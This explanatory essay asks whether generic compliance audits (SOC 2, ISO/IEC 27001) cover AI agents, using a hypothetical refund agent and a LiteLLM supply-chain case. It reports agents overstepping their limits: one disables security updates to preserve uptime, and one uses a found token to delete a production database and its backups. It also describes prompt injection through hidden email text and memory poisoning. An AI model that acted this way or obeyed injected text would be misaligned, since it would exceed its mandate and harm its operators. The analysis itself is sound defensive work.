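# Are generic compliance standards adequate for AI agents?

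## How compliance standards and AI agents work

A compliance standard is a published list of requirements that an organisation can adopt and then ask an outsider to check that it meets. In information technology, most of the requirements concern security, such as who can log in to a system, how the company approves changes to its software, and what it does after a breach. A security control is a safeguard that a standard requires and an auditor can examine. Some controls are technical, such as encrypting a database, and some are organisational, such as having a manager review the list of user accounts every quarter. Companies pay for audits because their customers want them. A hospital that hands patient records to a software supplier cannot easily inspect the supplier's offices, so it asks for an auditor's report instead. Enterprise buyers increasingly rely on these reports when they choose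 suppliers, according to *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026).

Vendors usually show buyers a SOC 2 report, which is American in origin, and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which is international. Both rest on generic standards, meaning ones whose requirements apply to any organisation or IT system, such as a payroll processor or a web host. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through tools, with limited human review of each step. Companies now use agents to answer customers, write software and move money, and the firms that sell these agents show buyers the same documents as other vendors. Whether the documents give assurance, meaning justified confidence that the agent will behave acceptably in its intended use, depends on what auditors examine and how agents differ from other systems.

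### How a company gets a SOC 2 report

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC 2 in 2011 for cloud and technology suppliers, as a successor to the auditing standard SAS 70 (see arc42's *SOC 2*). Licensed accountants, not security testers, carry out SOC 2 audits.

The company first decides what the auditor will examine. KPMG's *SOC2* (2025) recommends listing the main services or systems and then picking criteria that fit the company's commitments to its clients. The criteria come from AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), which covers the five categories named in its title. Processing integrity concerns whether a system's processing is complete, accurate, timely and authorised. A set of common criteria, on matters such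 as risk assessment, access and change management, applies to all five categories. Security uses only the common criteria, while each of the other categories adds some of its own. A company may choose any combination of the categories, including security alone. The systems, sites and criteria it chooses make up the scope of the audit, and a buyer learns nothing from the audit about what lies outside that scope.

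Many of the criteria include the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are the company's commitments to customers and the system requirements that follow from them. The company therefore partly sets the standard it is examined against, and it has less to prove if it has promised customers little.

Next the company writes a description of its system and controls, and management signs an assertion that the description is accurate. Then the auditor tests the controls. Secureframe's *What is a SOC 2 report*, a guide from a compliance-software vendor, says auditors interview the people who run each control, inspect documents, and test samples. For example, an auditor might select twenty-five employees who left during the year and check that the company closed each one's account. Finally, the auditor signs an opinion.

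The result is an attestation, which is an auditor's signed opinion on a company's description of its own controls. It is not a certification, which is an outside body's statement that a company meets a standard. People confuse the two often enough that a Journal of Accountancy podcast episode for accountants, *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, discussed the difference in April 2026.

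In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed as of one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period of some months, and lists every test with its result.

ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) is an example of the report a SOC 2 audit produces. It covers only the security category at ANS, a British cloud-hosting company, from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025. The auditor's letter, including the opinion, is three pages long, and the controls and tests fill more than 120. ANS relies on Microsoft's Azure for cloud hosting, but the auditor did not examine Azure. Accountants call this the carve-out method. Management may choose it over the inclusive method, according to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement by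 Blanco and Best on cybersecurity in health benefit plans. The auditor also did not examine the controls that ANS's customers have to run, so the opinion holds only if Microsoft and the customers carry out the controls they are responsible for.

The auditor also warned in the letter that it is risky to project the conclusions into the future, because controls may become inadequate as conditions change and staff may follow the procedures less carefully. The auditor signed the letter on 13 October 2025, and anyone who relied on the report in September 2026 was relying on tests of a period that had ended more than a year earlier. A buyer who sees only a SOC 2 badge on a sales page doesn't learn any of this, or which of the five categories the auditor examined.

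The AICPA is revising the criteria with AI in mind. A draft from October 2026 adds points on model monitoring, data poisoning, automated decisions and what the AICPA calls prompt manipulation (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt it early. A second proposal, from November, covers the criteria for the company's own description (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The AI additions are "points of focus", which are aids to judgement attached to a criterion. Under the AICPA criteria of 2017, nobody has to assess whether a company addresses each one. Unless that rule changes too, an auditor could sign a report under the new criteria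 without having tested for prompt manipulation.

### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish ISO/IEC 27001, a management system standard for information security. A management system standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assesses risk and reviews itself.

The company again starts by writing a scope document, which sets the boundaries of its management system. The system may cover the whole firm or a single product team. Isobitz, a small consultancy, lists the scope document first among the mandatory documents. The company then does a risk assessment, in which it chooses a method for finding and ranking its security risks, applies it, and plans what to do about each risk.

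The company bases its statement of applicability on that plan. An annex to the standard lists 93 controls in four groups: organisational, people, physical and technological (APNIC, *A comprehensive guide to achieving ISO/IEC 27001:2022 certification*, 2024). The company gives a reason for including or excluding each one (SafetyCulture, *What is the ISO 27001 Standard?*). A firm that writes no software could exclude the controls on secure coding and give that as its reason.

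An outside certification body then audits the company in two stages. According to ISMS.online, a vendor of compliance software, Stage 1 reviews the documents, and Stage 2 uses interviews and other evidence to check that people do what the documents prescribe. The Cloud Security Alliance says companies should expect a gap between the stages while they fix problems found in Stage 1. Once the company is certified, auditors return for surveillance audits over a three-year cycle. The anonymous practitioner guide *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* counts these audits among the costs of certifying.

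The certificate covers the management system, and the product only indirectly. In both procedures, auditors read documents, ask questions and check samples, but neither procedure requires them to test the product by attacking it.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, structured like ISO/IEC 27001, for organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI. NIST does not issue certificates for following it.

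### How an agent differs from a conventional program

An online shop that wants to automate refunds would conventionally use a web form with a program behind it. The customer enters an order number, and the program looks up the order, checks that the purchase is less than thirty days old, and pays back the price. A programmer writes every branch of the program in advance. A tester can walk through them, and the same input gives the same result each time.

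Now suppose the shop instead uses an agent that reads customer emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. An email arrives about a blender with a cracked jug. The shop's software passes the language model text containing the shop's instructions, the email and a list of available tools. The model produces a tool call, which is a request to run something outside the model, here a query to the order database. The software runs the query and adds the result to the text, and the model produces its next step from the longer text. That might be a second tool call, to the payment system, for a refund of £60. This repeats until the model writes a reply to the customer. Nobody specified in advance that this email should lead to those two calls in that order.

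The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-authored with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical. This is partly because models generate text with an element of chance and partly because the surrounding text is rarely exactly the same twice. If a tester sees the agent handle a cracked blender correctly, that is some evidence that it will do so again, but weaker evidence than the same test would give for the web form.

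The agent also reads text from strangers. The program behind the web form treats the order number only as data, but a language model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one run of text, with no firm barrier between them. This allows prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads and the model treats it as an instruction. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes direct injection, where the user is the attacker, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants the text in a web page, document or database that the agent will read later. The distinction is slightly less clear for the refund agent, since the customer both makes the request and supplies the material, but the shop faces the same problem either way.

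The agent needs credentials for the order database and the payment system, so it can send money by mistake. A chatbot without tools can't send a refund, though telling a customer something false about one may still be costly.

Many agents also keep a memory between tasks, which helps when a customer writes twice about the same blender. But an attacker can use an email to plant a bad instruction that stays in memory and can affect later tasks, an attack that Chhabra and colleagues call memory poisoning.

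Finally, the agent's behavior can change even if nobody at the shop modifies it. The shop probably rents its model from an AI company, and when that company replaces the model with a newer version, the same instructions and the same email may lead to different tool calls. This can also happen when a supplier rewrites a tool's description, because the model chooses tools partly by reading those descriptions. Supplier updates break conventional software too, but a broken program often stops or throws an error, whereas an agent with a new model may keep issuing refunds under a slightly different policy.

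### Five failures and four questions

The refund agent can go wrong in at least five ways that matter to the shop.

1. It obeys a hostile email. A customer writes that the jug is cracked and adds, in white text on a white background, that support staff have approved a refund on every order in the account. The model treats the sentence as an instruction and pays.

2. It has excessive permissions. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. The refund agent needs to look up the order in question and pay back no more than its price. If the shop gives it the whole customer database and an unlimited payment account because that was quicker to set up, every other failure gets more expensive. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case, an agent that sorts support tickets and receives broad access at start-up. An attacker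 takes over a scheduling component that the organisation never vetted properly, uses permissions that nobody rechecks, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

3. It exceeds its task with no attacker involved. The shop tells the agent to keep customers happy and close tickets fast, and refunding everyone who complains does both. The agencies' own example is an agent that has the job of maximising a system's uptime and switches off security updates to avoid reboots. Vague requests and long conversations can also pull an agent away from its instructions, as Chhabra and colleagues note, without anyone meaning harm.

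4. It leaves no record of why it acted. The payment system logs that the agent's account refunded £400 at 14:02. The log is accurate and looks perfectly normal. It doesn't show which email, or which sentence in it, led to the payment. Keeping everything is not an easy cure, since agents produce long, repetitive logs in which the telling line is hard to find.

5. It changes after an update. The shop tested the agent in March, the model's supplier shipped a new version in May, and the March results describe an agent that no longer exists.

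The failures overlap. A hostile email does far more damage if the shop has also been careless with the agent's permissions. Without a usable record, the shop may not be able to tell whether it was attacked or the agent overreached on its own.

Suppose, then, that a supplier offers the shop this agent along with a certificate, an audit report, a set of test results or a design that is supposed to make some failure impossible. The shop can put the same four questions to any of them:

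- What did somebody check: documents, a company's procedures, or the behaviour of the agent itself?
- Who checked it, and who paid them?
- For how long does the result hold, and does it survive a change of model or tools?
- Which of the five failures stay uncovered?

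## What critics mean by generic compliance, and the replies

A critic who calls a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate "generic compliance" usually means that the document would look much the same whether the supplier sold payroll software or an agent that issues refunds. The phrase bundles together four claims:

- The standards do not mention agents.
- They check an organisation's procedures and leave out how a particular system behaves.
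- They check at intervals, and agents change in between.
- They set out what a company should govern, but not the point at which software should block a bad action.

Critics switch between different claims, which makes their argument hard to answer. Some of these claims are much stronger than others, and the one about missing words is probably the weakest.

That claim comes mainly from Chris Hughes, who writes the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. He first published it on the website of Zenity, which sells software for securing AI agents. Zenity's staff profile, *Chris Hughes*, lists him as Vice President of Security Strategy. He later announced in Resilient Cyber that he had joined the consortium behind AIUC-1, a certificate written for AI agents, and praised it as the standard that agents need. He added that companies would need "comprehensive agentic AI security platforms" to prove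 that they meet it, which is roughly what Zenity sells. These interests don't make him wrong, and several people on the other side sell audits, compliance software or legal advice, so excluding everyone with an interest would leave few sources.

### Whether the frameworks mention agents

Hughes searched the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act for "agent" and "agentic". He reports finding neither term in any of them and calls the absence "a structural failure in the governance landscape".

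The search result is correct for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), whose main text does not contain the word. But Hughes also writes that the three documents never acknowledge AI that takes actions, and NIST's text counts against this. It describes AI systems as producing "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", with "varying levels of autonomy". A refund agent fits that description. Under the framework, organisations should keep an inventory of their AI systems, test them before deployment and regularly in operation, monitor their behaviour in production, and make someone responsible for switching off a system that departs from its intended use. A shop that did all this would have a decent chance of noticing when its refund agent overspent or behaved differently after an update.

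ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which came out before ISO/IEC 42001, contains a clause headed "Agent". oneM2M's *Agentic AI*, a page in a set of technical specifications, cites its definition of an agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and takes actions to achieve its goals. The word alone would not have helped the shop much, because this definition arguably covers a thermostat and nothing in it refers specifically to a language model that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

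NIST is now revising its framework, though perhaps not in the direction Hughes wants. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and NIST's notice of the revision does not mention agents.

The word count matters less than whether a rule can cover something it does not name. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on securing agents in healthcare, argues that it can. Its example is the HIPAA Security Rule, the American regulation on protecting electronic health information, which is decades older than these agents. The rule's access provision applies to the records an agent can open, its audit provision to logs of the agent's actions, and its transmission provision to whatever the agent sends out. The rule also requires evaluation, which can include checking whether the agent has drifted from its earlier behaviour.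 The paper finds this coverage sufficient "when interpreted in the context of agentic capabilities".

That qualification matters because whoever interprets the rule has to know what to look for. An engineer who has heard of prompt injection can read a rule about authorised access and conclude that hidden text in an email is a way around it, while one who hasn't may read the same rule and check only the passwords. A technology-neutral rule can cover agents, but how well it does so depends on the reader, and a buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell how carefully anyone read the rule.

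### Bringing agents under existing rules

CertPro, a firm that audits against ISO 27001, gives the most direct reply to Hughes. It concedes that the standard has no control written for AI agents but says "it does not need one". The 93 controls govern the processing of information, whoever or whatever does it.

Applied to the refund agent, CertPro's advice is roughly that the shop should enter the agent in its asset inventory, along with the agent's purpose, the model it depends on, the data and tools it can reach, and a named human owner. The shop should give the agent its own login with narrow permissions, and review them as often as it reviews the permissions of privileged staff. It should list prompt injection and memory poisoning in its risk assessment, and record what it decided to do about each. It should treat the model's provider as a supplier, with a contract and a review date. It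 should also log every tool call and write a plan for cutting off the agent's tools in an emergency.

Others have done the same for different standards. Bastion's *AI Agent Security Guardrails*, a vendor's guide, puts an agent's tool permissions under the SOC 2 access criteria. It puts changes to the agent's prompts under the change management criterion, so that the company keeps old versions and tests new ones. The Center for Internet Security, which publishes a general list of security controls, has written a companion guide for agents. Its *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* describes the guide as help for firms that want to stay aligned with the controls they already use.

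Following this advice would mostly solve the shop's problem of excessive permissions and give it a much better record of what its agent did. So the reply refutes the strong version of Hughes's claim, that companies turning to these frameworks will find nothing they can use.

It does less for someone relying on the certificate. CertPro writes that the risk assessment "must name agent-specific threats explicitly", but that is its reading of ISO/IEC 27001, which has no text specific to agents and lets each company choose its own method for finding risks. A company that never thinks of prompt injection could leave it out of the assessment and keep its certificate if the auditor doesn't raise it. CertPro also reports that its auditors "increasingly evaluate" how clients manage agents, which is good news but suggests that some audits don't cover this.

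A related reply is that agents bring few new risks. The opinion piece *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) states this position in its title, and its summary attributes the risk to inherited access. According to Docker, a software company, the agent in most deployments today has no identity of its own. It logs in with an employee's credentials and can read, change or delete whatever that employee can. If a company has let its staff collect permissions they don't need, which is an old failing, the agent gets those permissions too.

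This explains how large the damage can be better than it explains what starts it. A sponsored post by the firm QA, on the website of the professional association ISACA, describes an agent that hit a problem during a routine task, found an access token, assumed the token covered its planned action, and deleted a production database and the backups. The post doesn't name the company. Leaving a powerful token where software can find it is an old mistake, and existing access rules cover it. But a conventional program would not have looked for another way to finish the task.

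Inherited access also weakens the logs. Because the agent acts under an employee's name, every system it uses records its actions as that employee's. If the shop's agent uses a customer service clerk's login, the log will show that the clerk paid the refund. An auditor who samples those logs will find each entry complete and attributed to an authorised person.

### Checking procedures and checking behaviour

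The claim that auditors examine a company's procedures and not the agent's conduct is much harder to answer, because it is close to a description of what a management system standard is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal arrangements for AI agents, distinguishes two engagements a company might pay for. In one, a certification body checks the company's AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001, which yields evidence about how the company governs its systems. In the other, a practitioner uses ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, to examine whether a particular system kept to its mandate. The paper treats both as legitimate, but problems arise when a supplier offers the certification and a buyer mistakes it for an examination of the system's conduct.

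Hughes writes that SOC 2 deals with keeping customers' data separate in the infrastructure, but not in the agent's reasoning. A supplier might store two shops' records in separate databases, and an auditor could confirm the separation. But if one agent serves both shops and carries text from one conversation into the next, it can still paste an address from the first shop's records into a reply to the second shop's customer.

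NIST's framework is a partial exception, since NIST asks organisations using it to examine how a system behaves. But the framework is voluntary, and users can select among its categories. A supplier can tell a buyer it follows the framework whether it has monitored its agent in production for a year or only written a policy and appointed a committee, and no outside body is required to check.

### A 2025 attempt to measure the gaps

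Critics who argue that compliance falls short of security can cite percentages from *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). Five researchers reviewed three documents line by line: NIST's framework, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), and a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). They logged a "concern" wherever a recommendation could compromise security if followed as written. They rated each concern's likelihood on a five-point scale and its severity on a four-point scale, then combined the ratings into a risk level. Four industry experts reviewed a subset of the concerns in a roughly hour-long survey, and the researchers kept a reviewed concern if at least three of the four accepted it.

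The paper identified 136 concerns. Its abstract reports that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed and that 80% of the high-risk concerns in the ICO toolkit remain unresolved. The figure for ALTAI is 75%.

The study's formula defines these percentages as the share of logged concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high. They do not measure the share of all the risks an AI system faces, or how many of those risks a framework handles. A document with a single flaw would score 100% if the researchers thought the flaw serious. The percentages also do not match the counts in the study's text.

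| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from those counts | Share the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75.00% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80.00% |

By the counts, the three frameworks are nearly equal, and the ranking in the abstract no longer holds. The discussion section gives yet another figure for NIST, 56.41%.

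Another reason for caution is that the same five researchers found the concerns and scored them. Their close agreement shows that they applied their definitions consistently, but not that the definitions were right. The work, done between May 2023 and May 2024, is also not about agents and does not cover SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001, the documents that suppliers usually show. The researchers acknowledge that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were never meant as security standards, but they object to organisations using them as if they were.

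The researchers' specific concerns are more useful than the scores. Of the 78 they raised about NIST's framework, the largest group, 32, involved processes that the text leaves undefined. They also objected to phrases such as "acceptable limits" and "regular tracking", which each organisation can define as it likes.

The study's researchers had initially classed the ICO toolkit's recommendation to consult a data protection officer as impossible to enforce. They changed their minds after talking to the experts, because a company can document that the consultation took place. An auditor can therefore check compliance with the rule, but would be checking only a record of a conversation.

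### How long a result lasts

Hughes calls governance on an annual cycle "theater" when AI systems make decisions in real time. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) similarly argues that auditors who work from documents at human speed cannot monitor short-lived agents that act at machine speed.

This criticism is a little unfair to auditors. A company's financial auditors check afterwards whether somebody at the company was watching its payments, and nobody expects them to watch each payment themselves. The speed of tool calls is a good reason for the shop to monitor its agent continuously, and an auditor can check once a year whether it does.

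A better argument is that compliance checks can miss changes in an agent. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes an old weakness of SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. Staff gathered evidence at one moment, and it could become inaccurate if the infrastructure changed before they submitted it. Vendors such as Vanta, Drata and Secureframe reduced the work by connecting to a company's cloud, code and login systems and fetching the settings on a schedule. That helps with settings, but a model update can change the agent's decisions without changing any settings.

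*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the companies that build the most advanced models, sensibly proposes that auditors check each thing about as often as it changes. Governance, safety culture and incident response change slowly, so periodic deep assessments suit them. For claims that go out of date faster, the paper proposes live certification. Each certificate depends on a current record of the assumptions behind it, and is suspended pending review when one of them changes materially. According to the paper, nobody has agreed on how big a change should trigger a review. The lack of an agreed threshold would matter a great deal to a supplier whose model changes every few months.

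By this test, a yearly audit is a fine way to check whether former employees lose their accounts, but a poor way to check whether the agent still treats a cracked blender as it did in March. The criticism about timing therefore applies to the agent's behaviour, but not to much of what SOC 2 auditors spend their time on.

### Where to block an action

Independent researchers make the remaining claim most fully in two papers from April 2026. In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) compared fifteen research papers and nine official documents, the latter mostly from ISO and NIST. They found that the official documents define obligations but do not specify where a company should check an approval, how it should block an unsafe tool call, or what evidence it needs to reconstruct a disputed action. They call this the "governance-to-action closure gap".

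They also propose a test for deciding which rules software can enforce while an agent is running. The software must be able to detect the action before it happens, the rule must be clear enough for a machine to apply, and there must be time to step in. If any of these conditions isn't met, the next question is whether someone could at least reconstruct from the records whether the agent kept the rule. "Never refund more than the price of the order" passes because the shop's software receives the tool call before the payment system does and only has to compare two numbers. "Treat customers fairly" isn't clear enough for a machine to apply, so a person has to review the results.

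Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, considers a similar case, an agent that buys supplies for a company. A rule that a human must approve purchases above €5,000 can be written directly into the software that passes on the agent's requests. Koch made up the threshold and notes that nothing in the ISO or NIST documents implies one. Koch argues that an organisation can therefore satisfy a governance framework while the agent it deploys "still lacks meaningful runtime controls". Koch acknowledges that the paper relies on public summaries of the ISO standards, not on a reading of every clause, and that some norms, including least privilege, logging and approval steps, can be turned into software quite well.

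In a post on the ISACA site, QA makes the same complaint more bluntly, writing that governance frameworks "do not execute at runtime". No written standard does, but a standard can require controls that do, and an auditor can test them. The complaint is fair in that generic standards leave the choice of controls to the company. A SOC 2 auditor may well test a refund limit if the shop lists one among its controls, but has nothing to test if the shop has no limit.

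Lawyers writing in the Data Protection Report in April 2026 think much of this criticism is misdirected. They respond to an unnamed AI security vendor that had called SOC 2 insufficient for evaluating AI because an agent has no fixed set of behaviours, may call outside services that are not part of any planned workflow, and decides while running which tools to use. The lawyers treat all three reasons as admissions of bad design. They argue that in most settings an agent should have fixed behaviours, its developers should define success and failure in advance, and ordinary code should control which tools it can use. A model's responses vary, so if tool use depends on them alone, the agent will eventually use a tool in a way that makes the system unreliable or open to attack. The lawyers compare these limits to the control systems in modern airliners, which stop a pilot from pitching or banking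 beyond safe limits.

This is a good reply to the vendor, and it also applies to Hughes. If a shop gives its agent an unlimited payment account, that is the shop's mistake, because no standard required it.

But requiring literally fixed behaviours would remove the reason for having an agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* places an agent between an employee and conventional software because it can adapt when information is missing. OpenAI sells agents and has an interest in describing them this way, but the shop also wanted an agent for this adaptability, and its developers would be rebuilding the web form if they fixed every step in code.

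The lawyers' own analogy suggests a milder conclusion, that an agent can be unpredictable within limits and still be reasonably safe to deploy. A pilot uses judgement about wind and runway length when landing, but that judgement should only be able to "flip certain switches in the cockpit". Similarly, the model could decide whether a customer's description sounds like a cracked jug, while ordinary code refuses any refund above the price of the order. Engineers have several ways to enforce such limits.

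Even if the lawyers are right that an agent without limits is badly designed, buyers still need a way to tell a badly designed agent from a good one, and they hoped the certificate would provide it. A supplier that never built a refund limit, and never promised customers one, could receive a clean SOC 2 report without anyone being dishonest. The lawyers seem to recognise this. They write that they "might agree with the ultimate conclusion" about SOC 2, and they suggest that a company's own lawyers may be its best line of defence. They advise buyers to ask directly what the system may do, what it may not do, and how it enforces those limits.

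## LiteLLM: a certified AI tool that shipped malware

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that sits between a company's software and the AI models it uses. According to TechInformed, it gives developers one interface to more than a hundred models, along with cost tracking and budget controls. If the shop ran its refund agent through LiteLLM, it could switch model suppliers without rewriting the agent. But LiteLLM would hold the keys to the shop's model accounts, and it might well run on a machine that also stores the passwords for the order database and the payment system.

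In March 2026, attackers published two releases of LiteLLM that stole such keys and passwords. At the time, the company's website advertised a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The same firm reportedly handled both, and an anonymous whistleblower had just accused it of faking compliance. There is little evidence that a fake audit let the malware in.

### How the malware got into two releases

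The attack began on 19 March, when someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each new version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, describe three weaknesses that let the attack spread to LiteLLM. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to one known version, so the pipeline ran a compromised one. All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment. The passwords for publishing LiteLLM were stored in that environment as fixed values, where the scanner could read them although it had no need to, an ordinary breach of least privilege.

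The attackers used those passwords to bypass the pipeline and upload their own packages to PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install software. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so a developer who read it would have seen nothing wrong. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 followed thirteen minutes later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled the company's own.

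A bug in the malware led to its discovery. Version 1.82.8 included a file that ran every time Python started. According to the timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, this file accidentally set off a fork bomb, in which a program launches copies of itself until the computer crashes. It crashed a system at FutureSearch, which then reported the release to PyPI. The attackers tried to suppress the warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that hundreds of bots spammed the public GitHub discussion and that somebody closed it from the owner's account.

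LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. Integrity360's timeline makes it almost three hours, with FutureSearch discovering the malware at 11:48 and PyPI quarantining the packages at 13:38. The two accounts can't both be right, because the 40 minutes would have ended before FutureSearch's discovery. LiteLLM itself advised anyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems.

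The attack did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service or users of its official Docker image, a ready-made package with pinned components. The people at risk had installed LiteLLM from PyPI without pinning a version. Some had never chosen LiteLLM, because another tool, such as an agent framework, installed it for them. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. The headline omits "may have", and the exposed credentials were not necessarily used.

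### The allegations against Delve

TechCrunch reported two days after the attack that the start-up Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work. Delve sells software that helps companies collect evidence and prepare for audits, but it doesn't sign the audit reports.

The whistleblower had published the accusations a few days before the malware appeared. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, claims to work for one of Delve's customers and to have compared notes with other customers. The post alleges that Delve supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and offered every customer the same ten risks for its risk assessment. It also alleges that Delve let customers publish a page listing security measures before they had done any work, and drafted the auditors' conclusions for willing audit firms to sign.

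Some of this rests on a leaked spreadsheet linking to hundreds of reports. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an analysis found nearly identical boilerplate in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were identical in all 259 Type II reports, including a sentence with a missing word.

These numbers prove less than they seem to. Auditors use much of the same language in every opinion, and Delve says overlap is to be expected when customers adopt a common set of controls. A shared mistake is good evidence that the reports came from one template, but weaker evidence on whether anybody tested the controls. DeepDelver's more serious claim is that some conclusions were written before the audit period had ended, since no auditor can honestly report on how a control worked on days that haven't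 happened yet.

Delve denied faking anything. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that customers may bring their own auditor, and that the board minutes were templates for customers to edit. It also describes Delve giving customers a draft report before the auditors test the controls. This isn't necessarily improper, because somebody has to draft the customer's description of its system, but a buyer would want to know whether the drafts also contained test results.

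Kaushik, who runs Delve, later conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Kaushik announced that Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, halting automation that touched audits, and offering customers free re-audits. Kaushik also maintained that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it for a smear campaign. If so, that explains how the documents got out, but it doesn't establish whether the audits were sound.

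Both sides agree that the leak happened, since Kaushik had confirmed it to customers in December, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. The fraud is still an allegation, and neither an anonymous post nor the accused company's replies can substitute for a ruling by a court or a professional body. Even if DeepDelver is right about most of Delve's customers, that would not establish what LiteLLM's auditor did or failed to do.

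### A new audit and a second compromise

On 30 March LiteLLM announced that it would seek both credentials again, with help from Vanta, another compliance-software company, and with independent auditors. On 8 September it published *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, a notice of a few sentences that declares the recertification complete. The notice doesn't name the auditor, give the period covered or mention ISO/IEC 27001.

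Six weeks later, on 21 October, attackers shipped malware in LiteLLM again. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake in May, when an employee published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform on which LiteLLM ran AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and identified the key as one they had to revoke, but nobody revoked it.

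That platform held a GitHub access token so that its agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, and nobody had narrowed its permissions, so it gave control of every repository. On 10 October the attacker used the old master key to enter the platform and took the token, then stole tokens from two engineers.

Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule the same week to ship fixes faster, allowing any two engineers to trigger and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to trigger the malicious release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, though with more risk of detection.

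This time LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the malware, which stayed on PyPI for just under two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads and found that somebody was testing stolen cloud credentials within hours (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). When Martin wrote, five days after the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the October release.

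### False evidence, the wrong scope or a failed control

A certified company can ship malware because its audit was false, because the audit was honest but covered something else, or because a control failed after the auditor examined it. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and a buyer can't tell from the certification badge which one applies.

To show that LiteLLM's earlier audit was false, an investigator would need the auditor's working papers to check whether the auditor drew samples and ran tests before reaching conclusions. The investigator could also compare a control that passed with system records from the same months. If the auditor signed without testing, the wording of SOC 2 is hardly to blame, since even a standard that covered prompt injection in detail would be worthless if nobody ran the tests. The remedy would be to change who picks and pays the auditor, and to have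 someone inspect the auditor's work.

An audit of the wrong thing is harder to spot because every statement in the report may be true. The SOC 2 system description and the ISO/IEC 27001 scope document would show what was audited. If they covered LiteLLM's hosted service but left out the free package on PyPI and the pipeline that publishes it, an auditor could have worked carefully without examining anything the attackers used. The damage in March fits this explanation, since hosted customers were safe, but only those documents could settle it. In that scenario, generic standards carry some of the blame because they let the company choose what the audit covers. A stricter standard could require any firm that distributes software to include its release pipeline.

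To establish that a control had failed, an investigator would look for a written rule, signs that staff normally followed it, and a record of the lapse. The October incident fits this description fairly well, because staff knew they had to revoke the exposed key and the company chose to relax a strong approval step. The March incident fits less well, because LiteLLM lacked some controls altogether, such as pinning Trivy and keeping the publishing passwords away from it. No standard can rule out a lapse like October's, which is the kind ANS's auditor warned about.

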